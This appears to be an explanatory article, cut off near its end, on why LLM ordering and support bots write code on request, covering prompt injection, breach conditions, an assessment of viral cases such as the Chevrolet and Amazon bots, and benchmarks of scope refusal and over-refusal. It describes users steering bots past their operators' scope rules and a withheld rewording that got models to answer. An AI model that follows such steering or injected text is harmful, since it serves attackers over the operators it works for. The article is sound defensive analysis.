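# Unintended code generation as an attack surface in LLM applications

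## How an ordering or support bot works

Unintended code generation occurs when a chatbot deployed for another job, such as taking food orders or answering questions about deliveries, writes program code or web markup. Many of these bots use a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model is general-purpose, so if it can write a reply about a burger, it can usually write a working Python script too. In security, a system's "attack surface" is all the points at which an outsider can try to turn it against its owner or users. Whether a bot's ability to write code is part of its attack surface depends mostly on what the rest of the system does with the model's output.

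### The parts

A burger chain might put an ordering bot on its website. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The burger chain, as the operator, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads as text before the customer's message. These instructions tell the model to help with orders, stay polite and keep to the menu. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the application commonly resends the conversation history, meaning the messages exchanged so far, with each one.

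Each tool definition gives a function's name, a description of its use, and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and values that a request may contain. The burger bot has three tools, which find a restaurant near an address, add an item to the order, and check the status of a refund. A tool call is model output that requests the use of one of these tools by giving the function's name and arguments.

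According to Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request. Ordinary software performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives the tool's schema and whatever the tool returns, but never the program behind it. An operator can also turn on tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and code execution, but the burger bot has neither of these.

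The last part is the channel that shows the reply, such as a chat window on a web page or a text message. A text message can only display characters, but a web page may also interpret them as HTML or run them as code.

### An order, then a request for a script

A customer asks for two cheeseburgers from the branch nearest Station Road. The application sends the model the system prompt, the three tool definitions and the customer's message. The model returns a call to the restaurant finder tool, with "Station Road" as its argument. The application looks up the address in the chain's list of branches and finds one that is open until eleven. It then sends the model a second request, containing everything in the first plus the tool call and its result.

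This time the model returns a call to the add-item function with the branch, item and quantity. The application checks the item against the menu, adds two cheeseburgers to the basket and sends the new total to the model. The model then writes a reply listing the basket's contents and total cost. Because the reply contains no tool call, the application treats it as the final answer and shows it to the customer in the chat window.

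OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same procedure in five steps: the application sends a request that lists the tools, the model returns a tool call, the application executes it, the application sends back the output in a further request, and the model gives a final response or makes more calls. The burger order goes through the middle three steps twice. The model wrote two structured tool calls and a sentence, while the chain's own software read the branch list and changed the basket.

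While waiting, the customer asks the bot for a Python script that sorts a list of names. This is an off-purpose request, meaning one outside the job the operator deployed the bot to do. None of the three tools fits the request, and the model doesn't have to use one, because by default OpenAI allows a response to contain zero, one or several function calls. So the model writes a dozen lines of Python as plain text. The application finds no tool call, ends the loop as it did after the order, and sends the script to the chat window the same way it sent the price of the cheeseburgers.

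No Python interpreter (the program that runs Python source code) was involved, and the basket, branch list and refund records are unchanged. Whether or not any given screenshot of a restaurant bot writing Python is genuine, such a bot can do so because its three narrow tools limit the actions it can take but not the text it can write. OpenAI offers a setting that forces at least one function call in a response, but an ordering bot with these three tools still needs free text to greet people and ask whether they want large fries.

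### Why the system prompt enforces nothing

To keep the bot on topic, a developer can add a line to the system prompt telling the model to discuss only orders. This helps, but the line reaches the model as text, just as the customer's message does. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* traces the weakness to this shared format, which leaves the model to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's input by its training and the wording alone. Tool definitions also reach the model as text, since OpenAI inserts them into the system message.

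Older software had a similar problem and solved it. In a well-built website, the developer fixes each database command in advance and passes the visitor's input separately, so the database engine cannot run the input as a command. Language models have no such separation between commands and input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. In the 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier compares this to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried voices and switching commands on the same line, so a caller with the right whistle could phone for free. AT&T fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Schneier sees no such fix for LLMs at present, because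 they are useful only if the input can change what they do.

Providers train their models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, describes the Model Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. Finding out how often they do behave that way requires measurement.

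*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a paper from the security firm HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which two instructions conflict. When a user's request went against a rule in the system prompt, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. They followed rules that confined them to a permitted topic 97.1% of the time, but rules that forbade all tool calls only 53.2% of the time.

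The figure on topics is the relevant one for the burger chain, and it is fairly encouraging because a model instructed to talk about orders mostly does. However, it is an average over tests with a single user message each, so it is weak evidence about how a model handles a customer who keeps trying. The tested models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest. Overall scores, which also cover conflicts with text from tools, varied widely between models, from 32.9% to 97.8%.

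The wording of a rule also affects how often it holds. McCauley and colleagues found that, on a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, plain rules held 78.3% of the time and rules with added clauses against override attempts held 93.2% of the time. When the rules also prescribed the refusal, the score fell to 85.0%. But a model then had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal to pass, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that more rules were broken.

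*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports even less uniformity in a test of eight models on conflicts over formatting, vocabulary and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. These rules are low-stakes, and the pattern may not carry over to security rules. Still, it suggests that an operator who changes models cannot assume the old system prompt will work as before.

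The weak result for tool bans shows that writing "call no tools" in the system prompt relies on the model to comply. An operator can enforce the ban, whatever text the model produces, by supplying no tools and running no software that would carry out a call.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is input written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the operator's. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the chat. In the indirect form, it arrives in a document or record that the model reads. The burger bot is open to both, because users type into its chat and its refund tool might return a record with a free-text comment that an attacker could have written. The data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated the direct form publicly in September 2022, and *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named it the next day. *Not what you've signed up for*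 (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form.

If the system prompt doesn't mention programming, a customer's polite request for a sorting script is off-purpose but not obviously an injection. It becomes direct injection when the customer words the message to override the operator's instructions. In practice the boundary between the two is unclear, and the bot may give the same reply in both cases.

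On the available numbers, indirect injection is harder to defend against. When text returned by a tool conflicted with what the user wanted, the models that McCauley and colleagues tested upheld the user's requirements 69.6% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every one of these tests, while Qwen 3 235B passed 5.4%. Even a perfect score on a fixed set of tests does not guarantee that a model will resist other injections. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that even a clean separation of data from instructions would not be enough, because whether a model should act on something it reads depends on context that it often cannot check.

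### Four things that "code" can mean

A report that a bot "wrote code" can describe four quite different events.

- Text shown to the customer. The Python script above is an example. It consists of characters on a screen, and it does nothing unless the customer copies it and runs it on their own computer.
- Markup that a browser renders. Web pages consist of HTML, which can carry scripts inside it. If the chat page inserts the bot's reply as HTML instead of plain text, the browser will format it and may run what it contains.
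- A program that runs on a server. Here the application hands the model's text to an interpreter, perhaps because the operator wanted the bot to do calculations.
- A database query. The application sends the model's text to a database, which returns or alters records. The restaurant finder works differently: a developer wrote that query beforehand, and the model supplies only the address.

A tool call can also look like code because it is usually written in JSON, which uses braces and quotation marks, but it is closer to a completed form containing a function name and arguments. Its effect depends on what the operator's software does with them. Anthropic gives the examples of querying a database, making a web request and writing a file.

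The same text can fall under any of these headings. A line of SQL, the usual language for database queries, is harmless in a chat window but may be destructive if a database runs it. The danger therefore depends on whether the text reaches a sink, a place where text is treated as instructions to a machine, such as a browser page, an interpreter or a database.

### What a breach requires

Suppose that a breach means someone reading, changing or controlling something they had no right to. The argument to test is that unintended code leads to a breach only when three conditions hold together:

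- Steering: someone can get the model to write the code.
- Sink: the code reaches a component that treats it as instructions.
- Authority: that component can do something which the person behind the request could not do alone.

If only the steering condition holds, as with the sorting script, the harm is cost or embarrassment. The burger chain pays its provider for the extra text, and somebody may post a screenshot.

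The authority condition comes from an old idea in computer security, the "confused deputy". This is a privileged component that someone without its privileges manages to use for their own ends. David C proposes treating an LLM as a deputy that can always be confused, and designing the system around it to limit the damage.

The condition is easy to misjudge because authority is relative to the person making the request. Suppose the chat page does render markup, and a customer gets the bot to write a script that runs in the customer's own browser. The customer gains nothing, because they could already run any script there. But if an employee later opens the same conversation in a refund console that also renders markup, the script runs with that employee's access. In an indirect injection, the person making the request is whoever planted the text, and even an ordinary customer's logged-in session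 carries authority that person lacks.

On servers and databases, the damage also depends on what the generated code can access. An interpreter in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no access to files, credentials or a network gives an attacker little more than computing time. An interpreter that can read the application's database password gives an attacker access to the database. A query run under an administrator's account may expose every customer's data, but if the account is limited to the requester's own orders, the query returns only what the requester could already see.

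The argument covers only harm that comes through code. A bot can also cause harm without writing code, by misusing a tool the operator gave it for the job or by making a false promise in plain English. For example, OpenAI lists issuing refunds among the things a tool might do, and a burger bot with that power could pay out money in response to a persuasive message. For harm through code, a single well-documented breach would disprove the three conditions if the bot's code never reached a sink, or reached one with no more authority than the requester already had.

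## Which reports of bots writing code for customers hold up

News stories and security blogs have named at least five companies whose customer bots apparently wrote code on request: a Chevrolet dealership, Amazon, Chipotle, McDonald's and the Spanish supermarket chain Alcampo. The Chevrolet and Amazon cases hold up. The Chipotle case is in dispute, and there is little or no evidence for the other two. These much-discussed cases would be a natural place to look for a breach caused by unintended code that never reached a sink.

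Most of the reports began with a screenshot, which is weak evidence by itself because anyone can edit the text on a web page before capturing it. The evidence is stronger if someone else gets the same behaviour from the live bot, or if the company admits to it, since companies rarely admit to embarrassing incidents that did not happen. A denial is weaker evidence than an admission because a company has a reason to deny an embarrassing incident even if it did happen. Failing to reproduce the behaviour a few days later also proves little, because the operator may have changed the bot by then.

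### Chevrolet of Watsonville, December 2023

Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on Chevrolet of Watsonville's website when he noticed a chat window labeled "powered by ChatGPT". He asked it for a Python script to see how general the bot was, and it wrote one. White posted screenshots on Mastodon, someone else copied them to X, and strangers began competing to make the bot misbehave. One of them got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar, which involved no code.

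At first the press could not confirm any of this. Some screenshots showed the bot writing Python to solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About a day after the posts appeared, The Autopian tried what seemed to be the same product on other dealers' sites (*Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*, 2023). Those bots refused every question that wasn't about cars, and the Watsonville bot was already offline, so The Autopian left open whether the screenshots were authentic.

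The company that supplied the bot, Fullpath, confirmed the customer's report that the bot had written a script, although it had good reason to prefer otherwise. Fullpath sells marketing and sales software to car dealers, and its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, published an account on 21 December. *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023) lists a Python script among the "silly things" that people got out of the bot, along with a poem and a recommendation to buy a Tesla.

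Fullpath's figures are harder to accept as they stand, because the company gave two versions.

- In Horwitz's account, people made 3,000 attempts to get the bot to say silly things, and 99% of them failed. Separately, there were "hundreds" of attempts to hack the chat, and all of those failed.
- In an earlier statement, which appears in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath put the number of hacking attempts at more than 3,000 and claimed that the bot had thwarted every one.

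The 99% figure implies about 30 successes, or anywhere from about 15 to 45 if Horwitz rounded to the nearest whole per cent. That count covers poems and one-dollar cars as well as scripts. If the 3,000 silly requests and the 3,000 hacking attempts are the same messages, the bot did not thwart every one.

The two versions are consistent if "hack" in the earlier statement meant accessing private data. Getting the bot to write a Python script would then be a successful prank but not a hack. This reading is plausible because the same sentence adds that the bot never shared dealership data. But it would mean that the perfect record is about protecting data and doesn't show how often the bot wrote code. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and found that the bot had often refused silly requests, which supports the general picture but not the exact percentage.

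Even if the bot really did refuse 99% of about 3,000 requests for code, it would still have looked unprotected, because people had little reason to post the refusals, while any of the 30 or so successes could go viral. Screenshots can therefore show that a bot sometimes writes code, but they are a poor guide to how often.

For Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar*, a reporter also tested the bot of Quirk Chevrolet in Massachusetts. It discussed Harry Potter and espionage and wrote a poem about Chevrolet before the service suspended the reporter's access. This is a first-hand test of off-purpose use, but the reporter didn't describe getting any code.

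### Amazon, March to May 2026

On 6 March 2026, an X user advised people to use Anthropic's model Claude for free through Amazon's customer support. The post showed a bot answering a technical question about converting sensor data for use in robots. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (2026) identified the bot as Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app and website, and judged the formula in its answer correct.

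Tom's Hardware then ran its own test. Rufus explained the differences between two families of computer processor at the first attempt. It began to answer a question about whether the AI bubble would burst but stopped partway through, and the remaining attempts failed. As one reader commented below the article, a question about processors seems reasonable to ask a shop that sells computers. The test is therefore only weak evidence that Rufus would answer questions unrelated to shopping, and it doesn't show that Rufus would write a program.

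Better evidence came on 9 April from the trade publication CIO.com, in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). Its journalists replicated the misuse that people had been posting about and published the result. In the posts CIO.com describes, Amazon's bot had written code for the Fibonacci sequence, a standard programming exercise, and given a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com had no obvious stake in the outcome, and it evidently did not accept every screenshot, since it declined to vouch for the Chipotle post in the same article.

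It is somewhat uncertain which bot this was. CIO.com refers to a customer service bot and never mentions Rufus, while Tom's Hardware attributes the March post to Rufus. The two may well be the same system, since Amazon says Rufus handles deliveries, returns and billing questions as well as shopping.

Amazon's description of Rufus also makes the reports easier to believe. Rufus drew on Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom model, and software chose among them for each query. Rufus therefore had access to general-purpose models that can write code. Switching between models might also explain why testers got uneven results, although nobody outside Amazon could confirm this from the chat alone.

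The behaviour seems to have lasted for at least a few weeks. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), an article for customer service managers, reported on 24 March that Amazon had not tightened the bot's restrictions, based on a new example from Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research. None of these reports includes a comment from Amazon.

Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" on 13 May 2026, and there appear to be no published reports of the assistant writing code under its new name. Intelligencer's *Why Amazon Put Down Rufus, Its Loyal AI Assistant* calls the replacement "far from a general-purpose chatbot", but that describes what it is like to use, and the article doesn't mention asking it for a program. Amazon may have fixed the problem, or people may have lost interest in testing for it.

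### Chipotle, March to June 2026

A LinkedIn post in March 2026 showed a bot belonging to the restaurant chain Chipotle answering coding questions. CX Foundation treated the post as genuine and said Chipotle had since stopped customers from having irrelevant conversations with the bot, but it gave no source for the fix and quoted nobody at Chipotle. It attributed the post to the chief executive of Docket, a company it also recommended to readers who want to test their own bots. The chief executive therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, though that doesn't make the post a fake.

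When CIO.com asked Chipotle about the post, Sally Evans, the company's external communications manager, wrote that the "viral post was Photoshopped" and that the bot, called Pepper, uses no generative AI and cannot code. Chipotle declined an interview and did not reply when CIO.com asked what Pepper does use and why the company thought the image was fake. The apparent author of the post did not reply either.

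The statement about generative AI is the more useful part of this denial, because someone could in principle check it. Older chatbots recognise what a customer wants and pick a prepared reply, so they can't produce a new program on request. Either the image of Pepper writing a program is false, or Chipotle's spokesperson was mistaken about the company's own technology.

Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports, to the contrary, that developers discovered in March that Pepper would answer complex coding questions and write new Python. Gizmodo identified the software behind Pepper as Amelia, a conversation system built by IPsoft, and distinguished it from the many newer bots that run on ChatGPT. The contradiction remains unresolved because Gizmodo did not address whether Chipotle's version of Amelia included a generative model.

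Gizmodo covered ChipotlAI Max, a project that presented Chipotle's bot, Pepper, as a free coding assistant. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, released it after another developer, Maksim Soltan, had done similar work. Downes (2026) linked to the project in *ChipotlAI-Max* on 5 June and quoted its description of Pepper as able to solve programming puzzles and still available. Gizmodo reported that Chipotle quickly changed its product to block such projects.

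A working version of ChipotlAI Max would be much better evidence than a screenshot, because other people could try it and report if it failed. But Gizmodo did not describe its reporter using the project or getting code from Pepper in any other way. The project's 824 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub show that people liked the idea, not that the software worked. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project had started as a joke.

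Chipotle's reported change to the bot is also ambiguous, because a company would want to keep outside software away from its ordering bot whether or not the bot could write Python. Still, Chipotle's denial looks weaker than it did in April, since two developers have now publicly built on an ability that the company says Pepper lacks. None of these reports describes an independent test of Pepper, so the case remains disputed.

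If the project did work, its users got only free computing. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, told Gizmodo that it involved no hacking or password-guessing, and compared it to taking too many free cheese samples. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, saw more legal risk in Dezendorf inviting other developers to do the same with other companies' bots. Dezendorf himself told Gizmodo that the practice was "definitely not legal".

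### McDonald's and Alcampo, 2026

In the McDonald's story, a customer service bot called Grimace wrote working Python and then asked whether the customer wanted McNuggets or a burger. The story spread on LinkedIn and Facebook in spring 2026 with the suggestion that people could stop paying for Claude.

The main evidence against the McDonald's story comes from the magazine Fast Company. Cheng summarises its findings for a network of London business leaders in *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*. According to Cheng, McDonald's investigated internally and found no evidence that the exchange took place, and the screenshots and videos were probably fabricated.

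Cheng's summary is second-hand and not fully reliable. It dates the post to late 2024, more than a year too early, and calls the Chipotle image "confirmed Photoshopped", when Chipotle had only asserted this and had not answered questions about it. A company conducting an internal investigation also has an obvious preference about the result.

The evidence that the McDonald's bot did write code is weaker still. In *McDonald's Chatbot*, an article from the security firm NeuralTrust, Pignati (2026) states as fact that the bot wrote code and answered programming questions. Pignati names no customer, reports no test, quotes no response from McDonald's, and cites a blog post as the source for the incident. The article is dated 1 April 2026 and places the incident in April 2026, so either the bot's failure, its spread online and the write-up all happened in one day, or one of the dates is wrong.

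NeuralTrust updated the article in October 2026, six months after CIO.com published Chipotle's denial. The updated version still presents the McDonald's and Chipotle incidents as established and mentions neither company's denial. It also promotes TrustGuard, a NeuralTrust product that intercepts off-topic replies before customers see them.

Although Pignati is selling a remedy, the article's main technical claim is sound, since a system prompt does not remove a model's ability to write code. Pignati also argues that the McDonald's, Chipotle and Alcampo incidents confirm a pattern across the industry, but none of the three has been confirmed. The Chevrolet and Amazon cases would have supported the argument better, but the article doesn't mention them.

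The Alcampo report has even less evidence behind it. According to Pignati, the chain's bot was meant to help with groceries and opening hours but also performed programming tasks, and Alcampo "partially addressed" the fault. Pignati dates the incident only to 2026 and provides no evidence or reply from the company. Pignati may have seen Spanish press coverage or tried the bot in person, since NeuralTrust is based in Barcelona, but the article mentions neither. The incident may have happened, but there is currently no good reason to cite it.

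### Whether any of the code ran

None of these reports describes a bot's code running on the company's own systems. In the Chevrolet and Amazon cases, the code appeared as text in a chat window. Any code ChipotlAI Max produced would have gone to the developers using it. Even Pignati, who takes the most alarming view of these incidents, calls them minor, with no data theft and in most cases no direct financial loss.

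A screenshot can easily make it look as though a chatbot ran code when it only wrote text. If a customer asks for a program that lists Fibonacci numbers, the model can write the program and then write the numbers underneath. It may have produced both without running the program.

The lack of reports doesn't prove that none of the code ran, since outsiders can't see a company's servers and a company that discovered such a problem might not disclose it. But in the confirmed cases, the public evidence shows only that users got the bots to write code, not that any system executed it. The flaws that researchers found in Lenovo's and Eurostar's bots were more serious because web browsers treated the bots' replies as markup.

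Justin St-Maurice, a technical counsellor at Info-Tech Research Group, told CIO.com that an attacker who gets code out of a bot might wonder what else it would do. That gives a company good reason to examine its bot more closely, but a Python script in a chat window is not evidence of another flaw.

| Case | Evidence | Company response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet of Watsonville, December 2023 | Named customer's account and screenshots | Fullpath, the vendor, acknowledged a Python script | Confirmed |
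| Amazon, March–April 2026 | Users' posts; CIO.com replicated the misuse | No comment in these reports | Confirmed |
| Chipotle, March 2026 | LinkedIn post; later account in Gizmodo | Called the image "Photoshopped" and denied that the bot uses generative AI | Disputed |
| McDonald's, spring 2026 | Viral screenshots and videos | Internal investigation found no evidence, according to Cheng | Unsupported |
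| Alcampo, 2026 | Assertion by Pignati | None reported | Unsupported |

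## Why a model told to take orders will still write code

A bot's scope is the job its operator wants it to do. For the burger bot, that is finding a restaurant, taking an order and checking a refund. Scope is separate from safety in the usual sense, which concerns requests that could hurt someone, such as help with building a weapon. A function that sorts a list of names hurts nobody, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to refuse a request for one.

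A provider can't fix this by training the model to refuse to write sorting functions, because it also sells the model to software companies whose users want them. The model has only the context it receives to determine whether it is deployed as a coding assistant, where the request is in scope, or as a bot that takes burger orders. If the system prompt describes the job without addressing other tasks, the model has to infer whether the operator would object.

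### What developers want models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Under it, when a user asks for something that the system prompt neither covers nor excludes, Claude should lean towards helping, while judging what fits the spirit of the operator's instructions. In an example close to the sorting script, a software company uses Claude for customer service, and a user asks a general coding question. Claude can typically help, because the company would probably want it to.

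That reason is much weaker for a burger chain. A software company's customers may well write code, and helping them could keep them loyal. The burger chain pays for the script and gets little back, although it might not object to one short script for a waiting customer. Claude could defensibly answer or decline, but Askell and Carlsmith also treat needless refusals as a real downside, so Claude should probably answer when the case is doubtful.

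OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains an example that fits the burger bot better. A developer tells the model that it is an agent for a recipe app and provides recipes and cooking advice, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The instructions don't mention sports or forbid other topics. OpenAI still wants the model to decline and offer help with cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of the instructions. By the same reasoning, the burger bot should decline to write Python.

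OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, although the new version has a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. The burger bot should therefore probably still decline to write code. But OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, and a model might judge that the burger chain wouldn't object to a short script.

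Both companies ask the model to work out what the operator would want, but in Anthropic's example the model helps by default, while in OpenAI's it treats the job description as a limit. An operator can remove most of the ambiguity by telling the bot, in one added sentence, to decline everything except orders and refunds. Askell and Carlsmith explicitly allow operators to restrict Claude to their core use case, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries.

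Models don't always behave as these documents intend. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, reports average scores of 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution and 79% for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's specification. Those models are old, each was graded by a model from its own company, and the scores cover much more than off-purpose requests.

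### How often models refuse

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested scope directly. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a travel booker, and put three kinds of question to each:

- On-topic questions, 50 per assistant, which GPT-5 generated and three people checked.
- Plain off-topic questions, 3,351 in all, from a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and law.
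- Disguised off-topic questions, which were the same exam questions after another model had reworded them to resemble the assistant's normal work.

A good assistant answers the on-topic questions and refuses all the others. The table gives the English results for ten of the 26 models.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
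| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The customer who asks the burger bot for a sorting script does so openly, so the column for plain questions applies. The three largest commercial models refused at least 95% of those questions, which agrees with the 97.1% McCauley and colleagues found in 2026 for rules confining newer models to a topic. The cheaper models varied much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost every plain off-topic question, while GPT-4o mini refused most of them but also refused a third of the legitimate questions.

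Lei and colleagues conclude that all 20 of the open-weight models they tested (models anyone can download) are highly unsafe for purpose-specific work. That verdict depends on their scoring method, which averages the two refusal rates and then takes the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate, pulling the result towards the lower figure. Qwen-3 235B handled 99% of the on-topic and plain off-topic questions correctly, but its average refusal rate is 64.0% and its final score is 77.8%. A bot that faces determined attackers should be judged partly on disguised questions, but the combined score is too harsh for a burger chain's bot if most customers just want to order food.

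Language and reasoning also affected how often models refused. Gemma-3 27B refused 94.2% of plain off-topic questions in English but only 50.5% in Chinese. Letting a model reason before answering raised refusals of plain questions from 81.9% to 99.5% in Qwen-3 30B but lowered them from 96.5% to 37.9% in Qwen-3 32B.

The burger customer asked for a script after placing an order, and earlier messages can affect whether a model refuses. When Lei and colleagues put ordinary banking questions before an off-topic one, several models became somewhat less likely to refuse, though Qwen-3 hardly changed. Having already answered an off-topic question had a larger effect on some models. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one. Gemma-3 27B showed no such drop on plain questions.

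None of these rates comes from requests to write a program. Models might refuse coding requests less often than exam questions, since developers train them heavily to help with code, but the benchmark can't show whether they do. Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question outside the assistant's job by rewording it further, but they withheld the method. Two successes are too few to estimate how often this would work.

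### A tighter system prompt

The prompts in the main test forbade unrelated topics. Lei and colleagues also built the prompts up one section at a time to see how much that helped. The bank helper's prompt first describes the helper's role. Later sections list what it may and may not do, tell it to discard off-topic requests, and supply a fixed refusal, some examples and a summary.

With only the opening section of the prompt, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.4% of plain off-topic questions and Qwen-3 30B refused 29.8%. With the full prompt, they refused 70.7% and 82.3%. So a model whose prompt states only its job may answer most off-topic questions, although Mistral 24B refused 88.9% with the opening section alone. An early post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Limit responses to a certain topic not possible using api*, describes a developer's failed attempt to restrict GPT-3.5 Turbo to food recipes.

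Lengthening the prompt didn't always increase refusals. Llama-3.3's refusal rate rose most, from 32.6% to 73.5%, with the fifth section, which in the bank helper's prompt covers off-topic requests and attempts to override the rules. The rate peaked at 84.6% with the sixth section and fell as the last two were added. A longer prompt also costs more because the application sends it with every request.

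Acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99.5% to 96.3% for Llama-3.3 and from 90.6% to 71.7% for Mistral. Lei and colleagues call the effect marginal, which fits Llama-3.3, but a restaurant would notice Mistral's drop.

They also tried adding a reminder after the user's message. They reasoned that an off-topic message weakens the system prompt's influence because the message comes right before the reply. One version of the reminder tells the model to refer back to the system prompt, and another tells it to restate the question in its simplest form. Both require the model to decide whether to answer before answering.

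The version of the reminder that pointed back to the system prompt raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and lowered its acceptance of on-topic questions by only about one percentage point. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder cut acceptance of on-topic questions from 96.7% to 56.6%.

Suppose 1,000 people message the burger bot in a day, 990 about food and ten about programming. At Flash-Lite's rates, the bot would turn away about 430 food customers with the reminder, compared with about 33 without it. The reminder would prevent about six answers to programming requests, and only if all ten people had disguised their requests. Before using a reminder, an operator should therefore test it on ordinary orders as well as on unwanted requests.

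### A topic classifier

A topic classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that labels a message as on or off topic. The operator's software acts on the label, so the main model cannot override it, but the classifier can still mislabel a message.

A classifier that runs before the main model saves the cost of answering the messages it blocks. It needs the conversation as well as the latest message as input, because a message like "the second one, please" has no topic by itself. A classifier can also run after the main model and check the reply. This suits the burger bot, which has almost no reason to send anyone Python, so checking its replies for program code should cause few false alarms. But the chain has already paid for the reply by then, and the customer has to wait for the check to finish.

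Lei and colleagues used a classifier of this sort to build their benchmark. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, each exam question with an assistant's system prompt and had it classify the question as relevant or not. In their published instructions, they told the model to treat ambiguous questions as off topic. This rule is sensible for choosing test questions, but a shop that used it would turn away customers whose questions are unclear.

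Even a low rate of false refusals matters because nearly all the traffic is legitimate. A classifier that wrongly blocked 1% of the 990 food customers would turn away about ten people a day, as many as asked for code. Error rates differ between classifiers and between businesses, so the chain would have to measure them on its own conversations. If the classifier is a language model, the chain would also pay for an extra model call on every message.

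### Training for scope, or using a smaller model

An operator with access to a model's weights can train it further to refuse any request outside a domain. Lei and colleagues trained two models this way, using 2,000 examples from ten invented assistants. The examples paired on-topic questions with ordinary answers and off-topic questions with a fixed refusal.

The training backfired, reducing refusals of plain off-topic questions from 94.2% to 53.6% in Gemma-3 27B and from 59.6% to 2.9% in Qwen-3 4B. Both models also accepted more on-topic questions, so the training seems to have made them more likely to answer in general. One possible cause is that the models had produced the ordinary answers without any system prompt, which may have trained them to give system prompts less weight. This was a single method with a small set of examples, and better training might work. An operator would still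 have to pay for it and test it again whenever they changed models.

Lei and colleagues had more success with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals while it runs. With Qwen-3 4B as the bank helper, refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 50.0% to 70.3%, while acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 97.1% to 91.4%. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a burger chain that rents a model through a provider's ordinary interface couldn't use it. It also requires searching for the right settings for each model and task.

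Smaller models are cheaper to run, but they are still general-purpose models, and they are worse at following instructions. Llama-3.1 8B refused only 25.5% of plain off-topic questions. Qwen-3 1.7B refused only 18.5% of them, and it also refused 18.4% of legitimate questions.

An older chatbot that only sends prepared replies can't write code. But it copes badly with orders its designers didn't expect, and somebody has to write and maintain all the replies. A chain that bought a language model to avoid these problems may not want to use one.

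### Whether instructions can secure scope

The argument that instruction alone cannot secure scope has four premises:

- A scope rule in the system prompt is text, and the model follows it only as far as its training leads it to.
- That training is imperfect, so the model will answer some off-purpose requests.
- People can keep sending requests and changing the wording.
- A limit is secure only if it holds against people who keep trying.

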